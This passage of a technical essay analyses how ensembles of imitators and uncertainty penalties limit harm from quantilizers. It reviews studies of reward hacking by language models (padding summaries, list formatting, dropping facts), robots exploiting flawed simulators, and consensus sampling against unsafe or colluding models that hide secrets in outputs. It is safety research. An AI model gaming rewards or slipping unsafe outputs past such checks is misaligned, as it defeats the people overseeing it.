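The error of imitator i on action a is log p̂_i(a) − log p(a), the logarithm of its overestimation ratio. Suppose that, across a group of rare actions, these errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that any two imitators' errors have correlation ρ. With σ = 2, an error of one standard deviation makes the estimated probability about 7.4 times too high or too low.

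Actions drawn from an imitator are biased toward those it overestimates. If its log-probability errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this bias raises the average error among drawn actions to σ². With σ = 2 the average is 4, so the imitator assigns a typical candidate a probability e⁴, or about 55, times too high.

Now suppose the agent has k imitators and uses the geometric mean of their estimates. Drawing an action from one imitator raises that imitator's average error to σ², but raises the others' only to ρσ². The error of the geometric mean is the average of the members' errors, so among the candidates it comes to

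[σ² + (k − 1)ρσ²]/k = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The earlier acceptance step, which discards candidates at random until the rest follow the pessimistic probabilities, doesn't change this average. The table gives the typical overestimation ratio (the exponential of the average error) among the surviving candidates for several rules, with σ = 2 and k = 5.

| Rule | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
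| One imitator | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Geometric mean | 2.2 | 11 | 40 |
| WAIC score | 0.65 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Minimum | 0.44 | 3.1 | 21 |

With independent errors, the minimum and the WAIC score (the geometric mean lowered by the variance of the log-probabilities) typically fall below the true probability. When the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.9, every rule overestimates it by a factor of 20 or more. Adding imitators doesn't help much when their errors are correlated. Even with an unlimited number, the geometric mean would typically be 7.4 times too high at ρ = 0.5 and 37 times too high at ρ = 0.9.

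The typical figure also understates the danger, because the quantilizer's harm bound depends on the worst action it could select. At ρ = 0.5, one surviving candidate in a thousand has a geometric mean more than 1,300 times too high.

The figures in the table apply only if rare actions as a group can gain probability at the expense of common ones. If errors of this size affected every action, the errors would have to average −σ²/2 for each imitator's probabilities to sum to one. Every figure would then be 7.4 times smaller, but the ratios between columns would stay the same.

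### When subtracting disagreement helps

At ρ = 0.5, the WAIC score reduces the typical overestimate from 11 to 4.5, but dividing every geometric mean by 2.4 would achieve the same reduction without measuring disagreement. In this model, σ and ρ are the same for every action, so the members' average is statistically independent of their spread. An action with more disagreement is therefore no more likely to have an inflated average than one with less. Subtracting the disagreement lowers all the estimates but changes their order only by chance.

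A penalty improves the ranking when disagreement is larger for actions with larger errors. For example, suppose σ is 0.2 for familiar actions and 2 for unfamiliar ones, with ρ = 0.5 for both. The geometric mean is typically 2% too high for a familiar action and 11 times too high for an unfamiliar one. Subtracting the variance lowers the familiar estimates by less than 2% and more than halves the unfamiliar ones. Dividing every estimate by 2.4 would lower both kinds by the same proportion.

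Disagreement can also be smaller where the error is larger. The imitators' average squared spread is proportional to σ²(1 − ρ), so raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts it to a fifth, even though each imitator is as wrong as before. If the imitators share most of their error on one action and little of it on another, the first action receives the smaller penalty and has the larger overestimate.

### Imitated drivers on unfamiliar roads

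The closest direct test of these rules on imitators is robust imitative planning, a driving method that Filos and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each member of their ensemble learned to assign a probability to any path the car might follow. The planner adjusted a path in small steps to maximize the sum of the ensemble's combined log-probability and a measure of closeness to the destination. This kind of search can exploit an imitator's overestimates in much the same way as selection for high utility.

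For their main test, Filos and colleagues trained the imitators in a simulated town on demonstrations from the simulator's rule-based autopilot. They then tested the planner on kinds of road absent from training. Success meant reaching the destination without an accident or a traffic violation. They tested four to seven routes of each kind, with ten trials per route.

| Estimate used | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
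|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitator | 74% ± 11 | 70% ± 11 | 20% ± 9 |
| Average log-probability (geometric mean) | 84% ± 14 | 97.5% ± 8 | 38% ± 6 |
| Minimum | 87% ± 14 | 87.5% ± 13 | 42% ± 6 |
| Most optimistic member | 69% ± 9 | 75% ± 0 | 6% ± 10 |

The ± figures are standard errors, and they are large. Only the average on hills beats the single imitator by more than two standard errors, although the minimum on roundabouts comes close. The data are too noisy to tell whether the average or the minimum is better. The most informative comparison is between the minimum and the most optimistic member, because these two planners share the same imitators and search and differ only in which estimate they use. On roundabouts, using the lowest estimate instead of the highest raised success from 6% to 42%, a difference of about three standard errors.

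Even so, the minimum failed on more than half of the roundabout trials. Success rates don't measure how much overestimation was left, since a planner can also fail because none of the imitators can drive around a roundabout.

Filos and colleagues also tested the method on about 2,000 recorded scenes of human driving in Boston, measuring the average distance between the planned path and the one the driver took. Compared with a single imitator, the minimum reduced this distance by 10%, the average by 7% and the most optimistic member by 3%. The standard errors were much smaller here, so the order of the rules is more reliable. But these scenes weren't chosen to be unfamiliar, and the penalty matters least in familiar scenes.

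In an adaptive version, the planner hands control to the demonstrator when the variance of the ensemble members' log-probabilities for its chosen path exceeds a threshold. The imitators then learn from what the demonstrator does. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on validation scenes to give an acceptable rate of missed warnings. To check whether the variance gives any warning of a crash, they collected 50 scenes per method that ended in one and looked at the uncertainty four seconds earlier. The ensemble's variance was a useful signal, but a single imitator's log-probability was not.

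The adaptive planner succeeded more often on the hardest roads as it received more demonstrations. The demonstrator was again the autopilot, which can answer at any moment, unlike a person, who may need time to understand the traffic. Filos and colleagues caution that the method needs many demonstrations and can forget what it learned earlier. It also requests help only when the imitators disagree about the chosen path, so an error they all share doesn't trigger a request.

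A later test was much less favorable. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) ran robust imitative planning on 100 tasks in traffic in each of two simulated towns. The method failed 77% of the tasks in the town where the training data came from and 83% in the other, while a single imitator failed 65% and 74%. They were presenting a rival method, which failed 20% and 38%. They don't state whether the ensemble used the average or the minimum.

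The tasks also differed from the original ones. Samsami and colleagues counted a task as failed only if the car hit another car or stood still for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. The ensemble stood still in more than 40% of the tasks in both towns. Samsami and colleagues trace this to a false pattern in demonstrations, where a stationary car usually stays still for a while. Imitators that learn from the same demonstrations can all pick up this pattern. If they did here, combining their estimates could not have corrected it, which would explain why the ensemble had no advantage.

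*Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, used similar ensembles to predict how vehicles would move. The ensembles' uncertainty scores were not particularly good for detecting changed conditions. Together, the driving results suggest that the penalties help modestly on unfamiliar roads but not reliably in traffic.

### Penalties on estimated rewards

Most experiments with uncertainty penalties concern a different quantity, the reward that a learned model predicts for a response or an action. The errors in these experiments are errors in scores, not in an imitator's probabilities. How closely the two correspond depends on the agent. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to

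β(a) · exp(U(a)/λ)

where β(a) is the imitator's probability and U(a) the score. An error of δ in the score therefore changes the policy exactly as much as an error of δ/λ in the log-probability. With λ = 0.1, a score that is 0.46 too high does as much damage as a hundredfold overestimate of the probability.

An inflated score can move an action to the top of a quantilizer's ranking, but the quantilizer still takes it with probability at most β(a)/q. An inflated probability raises that limit. The reward experiments are therefore better evidence of how well a penalty detects errors than of how much harm it would prevent.

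Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two ways of building an ensemble of reward models. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times into a reward model. One type of ensemble combined five reward models fine-tuned from the same language model, and the other combined five fine-tuned from different language models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when choosing the best of 16 candidate responses, two reward models fine-tuned from different language models disagreed more than half the time.

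Eisenstein and colleagues generated many summaries of each forum post, picked the one with the highest average reward, and had a larger reward model compare it with a summary from the original system. Summaries picked by a typical single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble whose members shared their original training and 90% for the fully separate ensemble. Full separation removed about a third of the losses, and varying only the fine-tuning removed about a seventh. The arithmetic predicts this pattern if shared training raises ρ. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors, but a different language model used as the judge also preferred the ensembles' summaries.

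More cautious rules gained little. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain average usually did about as well as any other rule, and that the minimum did worse than the alternatives overall. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with the smaller models. The gains were probably small because the members' disagreement about these summaries was a poor guide to which scores were too high, so subtracting it mostly added noise.

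Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models against the ensembles and looked for patterns that all the members rewarded. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, only about 8% of responses were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected responses. After training, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. Summaries became twice as long, and a measure of how much they copied from the original post doubled. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong. The ensemble did not prevent any of these changes because all its members rewarded them.

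*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) explains this result with a theorem. Suppose each reward model comes from an independent training run of the same kind, and let r̄ be the average reward over all possible runs. As n grows, an agent that optimizes the average of n such models under a KL penalty approaches the performance of one that optimizes r̄, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A larger ensemble therefore brings the agent closer to the ideal if r̄ equals the true reward, but if all runs tend toward the same mistake, r̄ contains it and the agent gets closer to optimizing the wrong reward. This bias in r̄ corresponds to the ρσ² that remains in the geometric mean however many imitators contribute to it.

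The proven rate is not very reassuring when the KL penalty is weak, because in the worst case the constant in front of 1/√n grows exponentially with 1/λ. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the constant can reach about five billion. The theorem explains earlier results, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't run experiments with ensembles.

A penalty can be based on how unfamiliar a response is instead of on disagreement between reward models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its error is larger on unusual responses, and they use the size of that error as the penalty. Because this method needs only one reward model, it can catch a mistake that several reward models would share, provided the mistake occurs on responses that look unusual.

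Yu and colleagues had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and submitted the answer with the highest reward. With the reward model alone, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers, as the larger sets included more wrong answers with inflated rewards. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%, which was 1.5 percentage points below its peak.

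However, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward gave 80.3% accuracy, so the reward added less than one point at that size. On two harder sets of problems, using the reward lowered accuracy. The table shows accuracy at 512 answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
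| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K, so its results on the other two sets are encouraging. But if an agent does best when it ignores its score, it has no reason to search. Format may also explain part of the gain. In one of their examples, a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th after the penalty.

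Two further comparisons suggest that a signal of unfamiliarity does not necessarily track error. At the same penalty strength, accuracy was 74.9% when the second network had to reproduce the features of a random network, compared with 81.0% when it reproduced the reward model's. Larger second networks reproduced the features more accurately but were somewhat worse at selection, apparently because they also reproduced the features of unusual responses, which weakened the signal.

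### When a search finds errors that look safe

The experiments with language models involve nothing directly comparable to physical harm. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that handle objects near obstacles and human hands. A fixed policy proposed N movements, a simulator predicted and scored the result of each, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. N was at most 75, and at that value the search puts the same upper limit on each movement's probability as a quantilizer with q = 1/75.

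Khattar and colleagues deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator. In one version, the positions of objects were off by around 10 centimeters, and in the others the robot's simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly. Without any search, the robot completed 43.8% of the tasks safely and violated a safety rule in 10.3% of the attempts. Searching through 75 candidates with a perfect simulator raised safe completion to 49.8% and lowered violations to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, the averages were 47.0% and 9.1%. The errors eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and about four-fifths of the reduction in violations.

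Performance on some tasks got worse with more search. With an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving people fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed the effect clearly, and it has only 50 attempts at each setting.

They also tried rejecting every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. On the same set of saved decisions, unsafe movements got through 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The filter relied on the same wrong predictions as the score, and a larger search found more movements that were wrongly classified as safe. An ensemble whose members share an error would have the same weakness.

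The study did not test an uncertainty penalty, but it tested a simple alternative. Instead of always taking the top-scoring movement, the robot picked at random among the candidates, favoring those with higher scores. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The improvement was similar when the arm responded too strongly and smaller when positions were misjudged. No single degree of randomness was best for every kind of error. The corresponding change to a quantilizer would be to raise q, which limits the damage from all errors without detecting them.

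Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training can make reward exploitation more damaging. They trained a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly the training kept it close to the original model. They then trained each version further against the average of three reward models and measured its real accuracy on math problems. Their measure of the damage from exploiting the reward was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

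This is weak evidence against uncertainty penalties. The experiment didn't penalize disagreement, and it tested only one pair of model types at three settings. A perfect ordering of three settings is unremarkable. The conservatism setting also controlled the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the effect can't be attributed to the first. Sahoo and colleagues found almost the same variety of responses at all three settings, and the responses were closest to the reward models' data at the most conservative one. These measurements conflict with their proposal that conservative training makes a model's responses less varied and pushes them away from that data.

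The damage measure is also questionable. It compares how much the predicted and true rewards have changed relative to their starting values, and it counts only the periods in which the predicted reward is ahead. In the least conservative run, the difference reached −3 million at one point, probably because the calculation divides by the starting accuracy, which was close to zero. The results support only a narrower conclusion, that keeping a model close to its starting point doesn't by itself protect it from later training against a flawed reward. The three reward models disagreed slightly more about the most conservative version, but the second stage didn't use that disagreement.

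### How often different models make the same error

How much an ensemble helps depends on ρ. Several recent studies estimate similar quantities for language models, but they measure answers and judgments rather than the log-probabilities of rare actions, so their estimates can only suggest a plausible range for ρ.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, where most questions had nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but models with neither in common also agreed far more often than chance.

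Agreement can be even higher in a specialized field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. As a penalty, the minimum avoids an error if even one member does. If imitators behaved the same way, the minimum could block many overestimates that a majority shares, but it would also block many good actions that a single member wrongly considers improbable.

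Two studies of language models as judges convert correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have correlation ρ, the usual formula is

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average error left in the geometric mean, σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), equals σ²/n. An estimate of n from judges can therefore stand in for the number of independent imitators, although judges make different kinds of errors than imitators do.

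*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones. With σ = 2, an ensemble like this would leave a typical overestimate of 5 to 7.4 times, compared with 1.6 times for nine independent imitators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, which would leave an overestimate of about 3.1 times.

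The second of these papers also compared two judges whose training differed only in the random seed, which is the easiest way to build an ensemble. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In the five-imitator example, these values would leave typical overestimates of about 7 to 8 times for different seeds and 4.8 times for different models. Using different models helps, but most of the gap to the ideal figure of 2.2 remains.

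*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. Three models from different companies forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the errors of their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.77. At that value, three imitators with σ = 2 would typically leave an overestimate by a factor of about 30. Spiro's figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it measures each forecast against the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so chance in the events themselves appears as shared error. Even the errors of two forecasters who both knew the exact probabilities would have a correlation of 1. The models also date from around 2024.

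LeBrun and colleagues' artificial languages would allow a more direct measurement, because the true probability of every sentence is known. Researchers could train several models on the same language and compare them on the sentences each one overestimates most, which a search would be likely to find.

Combining imitators may also help less as they become more accurate. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors coincided, even after accounting for company, architecture and size. Suppose that progress reduces σ from 2 to 1 but raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.9. The typical overestimate left by the geometric mean of five imitators would fall from 11 times to 2.5 times, but the ensemble would remove only 8% of a single imitator's average log error, compared with 40% before.

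## How much utility does caution cost?

A penalty can reduce an agent's usefulness in three ways. It penalizes good actions that people rarely take along with the bad ones, it makes the agent abstain or ask for help more often, and it requires several imitators instead of one. These losses depend mainly on how much the imitators disagree about harmless behavior, so they can be large even when no dangerous action is available.

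### Good actions lost with the bad

In the example with the harmful action X and the harmless action G, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected utility of 8.00 when it uses the true probabilities and 7.40 when it uses the minimum of the three imitators' estimates. It loses 0.60 because imitator 3 underestimates G's probability, so ordinary actions, which are worth 3 less than G, fill a fifth of the selection.

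The plain mean gets a measured utility of 8.67 because with it the agent takes X a third of the time. By comparison, the minimum appears to lose 1.27, more than twice its real loss. An operator who tuned the penalty to maximize measured utility would therefore switch it off. Now suppose the operator doesn't know whether X is harmful. If X is harmless, the minimum loses 1.27 per decision. If X does harm of 1000, in the same units as utility, the minimum prevents expected harm of about 337. The penalty is then worth having if the chance that X is harmful is above about 0.4%.

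Imitator 3's error on G was small, but errors on rare actions can be much larger. In the earlier model of five imitators, the errors in log-probability had a standard deviation of 2. For a good rare action chosen in advance, the minimum of the five probabilities is then typically about 10% of the true probability if the errors are independent, 19% if their correlation is 0.5, and 48% if it is 0.9. Caution therefore suppresses good rare actions least when the imitators share most of their errors, but it also achieves least then. At a correlation of 0.9, the minimum still leaves a typical candidate 21 times too probable. The language models that LeBrun and colleagues tested already gave rare but genuine sentences too little probability, and a penalty would lower it further.

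The loss in utility depends on what replaces the lost action. If ordinary actions had a utility of 7.9, losing a fifth of G would lower utility by only 0.02.

### A stricter penalty or a larger q

Raising q also makes the agent safer, because it then searches less and imitates more. The table compares the two kinds of caution in the same example.

| Estimate | q | Share of X | Expected harm | Expected utility |
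|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.01 | 33.7% | 337 | 8.67 |
| Plain mean | 0.1 | 3.4% | 34 | 5.47 |
| Plain mean | 1 | 0.34% | 3.4 | 5.05 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 7.40 |
| Minimum | 0.02 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 6.20 |

Without a penalty, raising q to 0.1 removes most of the agent's advantage over plain imitation and still leaves harm far above the limit of 0.1. Even at q = 1, where the agent only imitates, harm is 34 times the limit. The mean overestimates X by a factor of 3,367, and no value of q can make up for that.

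Making the penalty stricter can sacrifice much less utility. If two of the three imitators gave X a probability of 0.01, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean would let the agent take X 19.5% of the time. Subtracting 1.5 standard deviations would remove X and reduce G's share only from 80.5% to 75.5%. Expected utility would then be about 7.27, compared with 8.00 for the true probabilities.

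A larger q works better than a stricter penalty against errors that all the imitators share. If all three gave X a probability of 0.01, every penalty rule would leave expected harm at 1000, whereas raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 would cut it to 100. It therefore makes sense to use the penalty for errors on which the imitators disagree, and to set q according to how large a shared error seems plausible. A stricter penalty isn't always better even when it works as intended. On hills, the driving planner of Filos and colleagues succeeded more often with the average than with the minimum, although the difference was within the noise.

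### Paying with abstention

When the pessimistic probabilities add up to less than q, the agent sometimes has to abstain or ask for help. This can happen often even when the true model is on the agent's list. In one such toy problem, the pessimistic Bayesian imitator made almost 500 queries per run.

Consensus sampling, the source of the acceptance step described earlier, gives the clearest account of this trade-off. Its user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The pessimistic probability of an output y is m(y), the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it. In each round, the method draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability m(y)/p̄(y). It tries up to R rounds and abstains if they all fail. A round returns y with probability m(y), so it returns something with probability Z, the sum of m(y)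 over all outputs. This gives

P(abstain) = (1 − Z)^R

P(unsafe output) ≤ R · (average risk of the safest s models)

where a model's risk is the probability that it produces an unsafe output. The second line holds because m(y) can't exceed the average probability of y under any s of the models, including the safest ones. The method's inventors also prove a more intuitive version. However the unsafe models behave, the result is the same as if an adversary saw R outputs drawn from the safe models and chose one of them or abstained. More rounds make abstention less likely but give the adversary more to choose from.

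The bound of R is somewhat loose. If A is the probability that the method answers at all, it returns each output with probability A · m(y)/Z, so the exact multiplier on risk is at most A/Z. The optimality result is that any other method that answers at least as often must have a larger worst-case multiplier, where the worst case covers every possible output and every choice of which s models are safe. This is because a method's output probabilities add up to its answering rate, so if another method gives some output less probability than consensus sampling does, it must give some other output more. The s models that give that other output the lowest probabilities might be the safe ones.

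Z therefore limits how often an agent can answer at a given multiplier. If Z is 0.1, an agent that always answers has a multiplier of at least 10, and one that needs to keep the multiplier at 5 must abstain at least half the time. The result doesn't account for how useful the answers are. Consensus sampling returns the first output it accepts, and a quantilizer has to add its own ranking.

A hostile model can reduce Z by giving almost no probability to anything the others produce, but it can't reduce Z to zero if most of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the probability of abstaining after ten rounds is at most 35%.

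The inventors tested the method on 64-bit strings from two safe sources and one unsafe one. One safe source was uniformly random, and the other produced slightly more ones than zeros. The unsafe source produced strings with a secret of 1 to 16 bits at fixed positions, and any string containing the secret counted as unsafe. They ran 20,000 trials per setting, with R from 1 to 5 rounds. A one-bit secret appears by chance in about half of the safe strings, so the method has little to suppress. A 16-bit secret appears in only about one in 65,536 strings from the uniform source, and the method suppresses it strongly. For a secret of that length, the formula gives an abstention rate of about 56% after one round and 6% after five.

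A second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, which generates images. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a 20-digit credit card number in images that looked normal. Averaging the three sources would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of them with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%.

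The image experiment was an easy test of overlap because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The unsafe source assigned ordinary images zero probability. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for this setup, and the results roughly match. Separately trained imitators would overlap less.

### Why overlap shrinks with length

Small differences in habit add up over a long output. Suppose each sentence has one optional comma, which one imitator includes 55% of the time and another 45%. For a single sentence, their overlap (the sum of the lower of their two probabilities for each possible output) is 90%. For 100 sentences it is about 32%, and for 1,000 it is about 0.15%, because you can then almost always tell from the number of commas which imitator wrote the text. Taking the minimum separately for each sentence shrinks the overlap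 much faster, to 1 part in 38,000 after 100 sentences. If each imitator instead repeated its first choice in every later sentence, the overlap would stay at 90% for any length.

Vyas and colleagues measured the overlap between two language models trained on separate parts of a web text dataset. Taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities at each token lost an average of 0.228 bits per token for models with 350 million parameters and 0.508 for models with 125 million. Each bit lost halves the remaining probability. The table shows how much probability would remain if every token lost the average amount.

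| Length | 350 million parameters | 125 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 85% | 70% |
| 10 tokens | 21% | 3% |
| 100 tokens | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ |

An agent that abstained with the missing probability would almost never finish a paragraph. Taking the minimum over whole texts loses less probability. The overlap between two distributions can't exceed their geometric mean summed over all outcomes. For the larger models, the geometric mean loses at most 0.058 bits per token. At that rate, the overlap would be at most 2% for 100 tokens and 0.03% for 200. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might still fill its selection at 100 tokens, but at 200 it would abstain at least 97% of the time.

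These models were small even by 2023 standards, and the larger ones lost less than half as much per token as the smaller ones, so current models may overlap considerably more. But to keep 1% of the probability over a 1,000-token plan, the stepwise minimum could lose only 0.0066 bits per token, about 1/34 of what the larger models lost.

Vyas and colleagues' language models never abstained, because the method rescaled the probabilities at every token. The combined models were slightly more accurate than the separate ones, with a log loss of 3.16 instead of 3.20 for the larger size and 3.78 instead of 3.87 for the smaller. But rescaling weakens the guarantee, because it adds back the 0.228 bits at each token. After 100 tokens, the multiplier on an unwanted output's probability can reach 7 million.

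In another experiment, they avoided most rejections by tolerating a great deal of disagreement. They added many copies of two extra images to a set of small pictures, then split the set in half so that each extra image was in a different half. They trained one image generator on the full set and one on each half. The combined system rejected a picture only if the full model gave it more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times the probability that at least one of the other two did. It rejected 3.5% of the pictures, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures was a copy of an extra image. The copies were easy to remove because their probability ratios were far larger than those of the other pictures.

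The formal guarantee is that the system is at most about 2⁵⁰¹ times as likely to copy an image as a model that never saw it. Vyas and colleagues point out that this bound might still be useful, because such a model might reproduce a given image exactly with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The same bound would be useless for a harmful action that people take once in a million decisions. So tolerance can preserve almost all utility in practice, but only by relying on a gap between good and bad candidates that the guarantee doesn't cover.

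Overlap is easier to achieve when there are few possible outputs, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer outputs, the consensus sampling paper suggests steering all the models toward a common distribution, such as that of a small trusted model. This could be counterproductive for imitators. If the common distribution overestimated the probability of a harmful action, all the imitators might adopt the same error, and the agent would abstain less often because it could no longer detect the problem.

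### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, reliable consensus sampling, that never abstains. It keeps a record of the rejected outputs. If all R rounds fail, it takes the outputs that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them, and returns the one with the largest sum of its k − s highest probabilities. Its risk is at most

R · (average risk of the safest s models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

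where ρ is the probability that this last step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is reasonable if Z is, say, 0.4. If Z is one in 7 million, as in the example with 100 tokens, the last step would decide almost every answer unless R were in the millions. Nothing limits ρ in that case. The last step also favors outputs with high estimates from a few models, which is how X looks when one imitator overestimates it.

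The paper reports tests of both methods on probability distributions based on three Qwen language models, with altered copies as the unsafe models. Its "safe rate" is the share of runs in which a safe model produced the final answer, so abstaining lowers it. The table lists abstentions separately from answers produced by unsafe models.

| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
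|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority of models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | Reliable variant | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half of models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | Reliable variant | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | Reliable variant | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The paper presents the higher safe rates as a gain in both safety and utility. The gain in utility is large, but the variant also returned answers from unsafe models about twice as often as the original when a minority of the models were unsafe or when they colluded. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad those answers are compared with no answer. The experiment can't settle that, because it recorded which model produced an answer but not whether the answer was harmful. For a quantilizer meant mainly to avoid rare catastrophes,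 abstaining is probably preferable whenever someone can take over. The paper also describes a compromise in which the system flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain.

### The cost of several models

Training five imitators takes about five times as much compute as training one of the same size. Each imitator also has to score every candidate, so an agent that draws 100 candidates needs 500 scores. Scoring a finished text is usually faster than writing one, because a language model can process all of its tokens at once. When the imitators disagree, the agent rejects candidates and has to draw more, which takes additional compute.

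A fixed budget could train either five imitators or one larger one. The measurements of Cao and colleagues suggest that size alone reduces errors only a little. If errors on rare actions shrank with model size at the rates they found for text and code, an imitator five times smaller would have errors about 1.1 to 1.6 times as large. An ensemble could easily make up for this if its members' errors were mostly independent, but not if they were nearly identical. Ensembles whose members share their original training take less compute to train, but in the summarization experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues they removed fewer errors than ensembles whose members were trained separately from the start.

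### When pessimism is the right policy

The costs so far assume that pessimism is worth having in principle. The theory of batch bandits examines this assumption for uncertain rewards. In a batch bandit problem, a learner has a fixed record of past choices and their rewards, and must pick one action without collecting more data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied rules that pick the action with the highest value of

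μ̂(a) + α/√n(a)

where μ̂(a) is the action's average reward in the data and n(a) is the number of times it appears. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 makes it greedy, meaning that it trusts the averages. The rule's regret is how much worse its choice is than the best action, on average.

Xiao and colleagues proved that all three kinds of rule are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α isn't too far from zero. No other rule, then, has much smaller worst-case regret. The worst case depends on the action with the least data. Nobody can estimate that action's value to better than about 1/√n(a), and adjusting the estimate up or down doesn't add information.

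The rules differ on particular problems. Pessimism works well if at least one good action appears often in the data. Optimism works well if all the actions worse than some good action appear often, because the learner then knows what to avoid. If the data contain many examples of bad actions and almost none of good ones, a pessimistic rule picks a familiar bad action and an optimistic rule picks an unfamiliar good one. Xiao and colleagues also proved that for any rule, there is a problem on which some other minimax-optimal rule has far smaller regret.

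They nevertheless found two arguments for pessimism. First, when they chose at random which actions had plenty of data, pessimism and optimism each won half the time with two actions, but the pessimistic rule was the best of the three on a growing share of problems as the number of actions increased. Second, demonstrators usually repeat actions that work, so a good action is more likely to be well represented in the data.

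The other argument is that a pessimistic rule, unlike a greedy or optimistic one, is almost optimal if its regret counts for less on problems where the value of the best action is hard to estimate. Let b(a) be the margin that the rule subtracts from the estimated value of action a, and suppose that every true value lies within its margin of the estimate. As with the pessimistic scores described earlier, the regret is then at most the amount by which the reduced estimate understates the value of the best action a*, which can't exceed 2b(a*). Uncertainty about bad actions doesn't affect this limit. The X and G example behaves similarly, since the utility lost by using the minimum depends on how much the imitators disagree about G.

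*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies how the value of pessimism depends on who produced the data. Its measure, C*, is 1 divided by the share of the data in which the best action appears. C* equals 1 if the data come from an expert who always takes the best action, and 100 if that action appears 1% of the time.

The greedy rule can fail badly even with nearly expert data. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up more than 90% of the data. Many other actions give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of them appears only once in the data and happens to give 1, the greedy rule picks it over the best action. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the greedy rule's regret can stay constant in problems like this, however many examples it has. The pessimistic rule's regret shrinks roughly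 in proportion to √(C*/N), where N is the number of examples.

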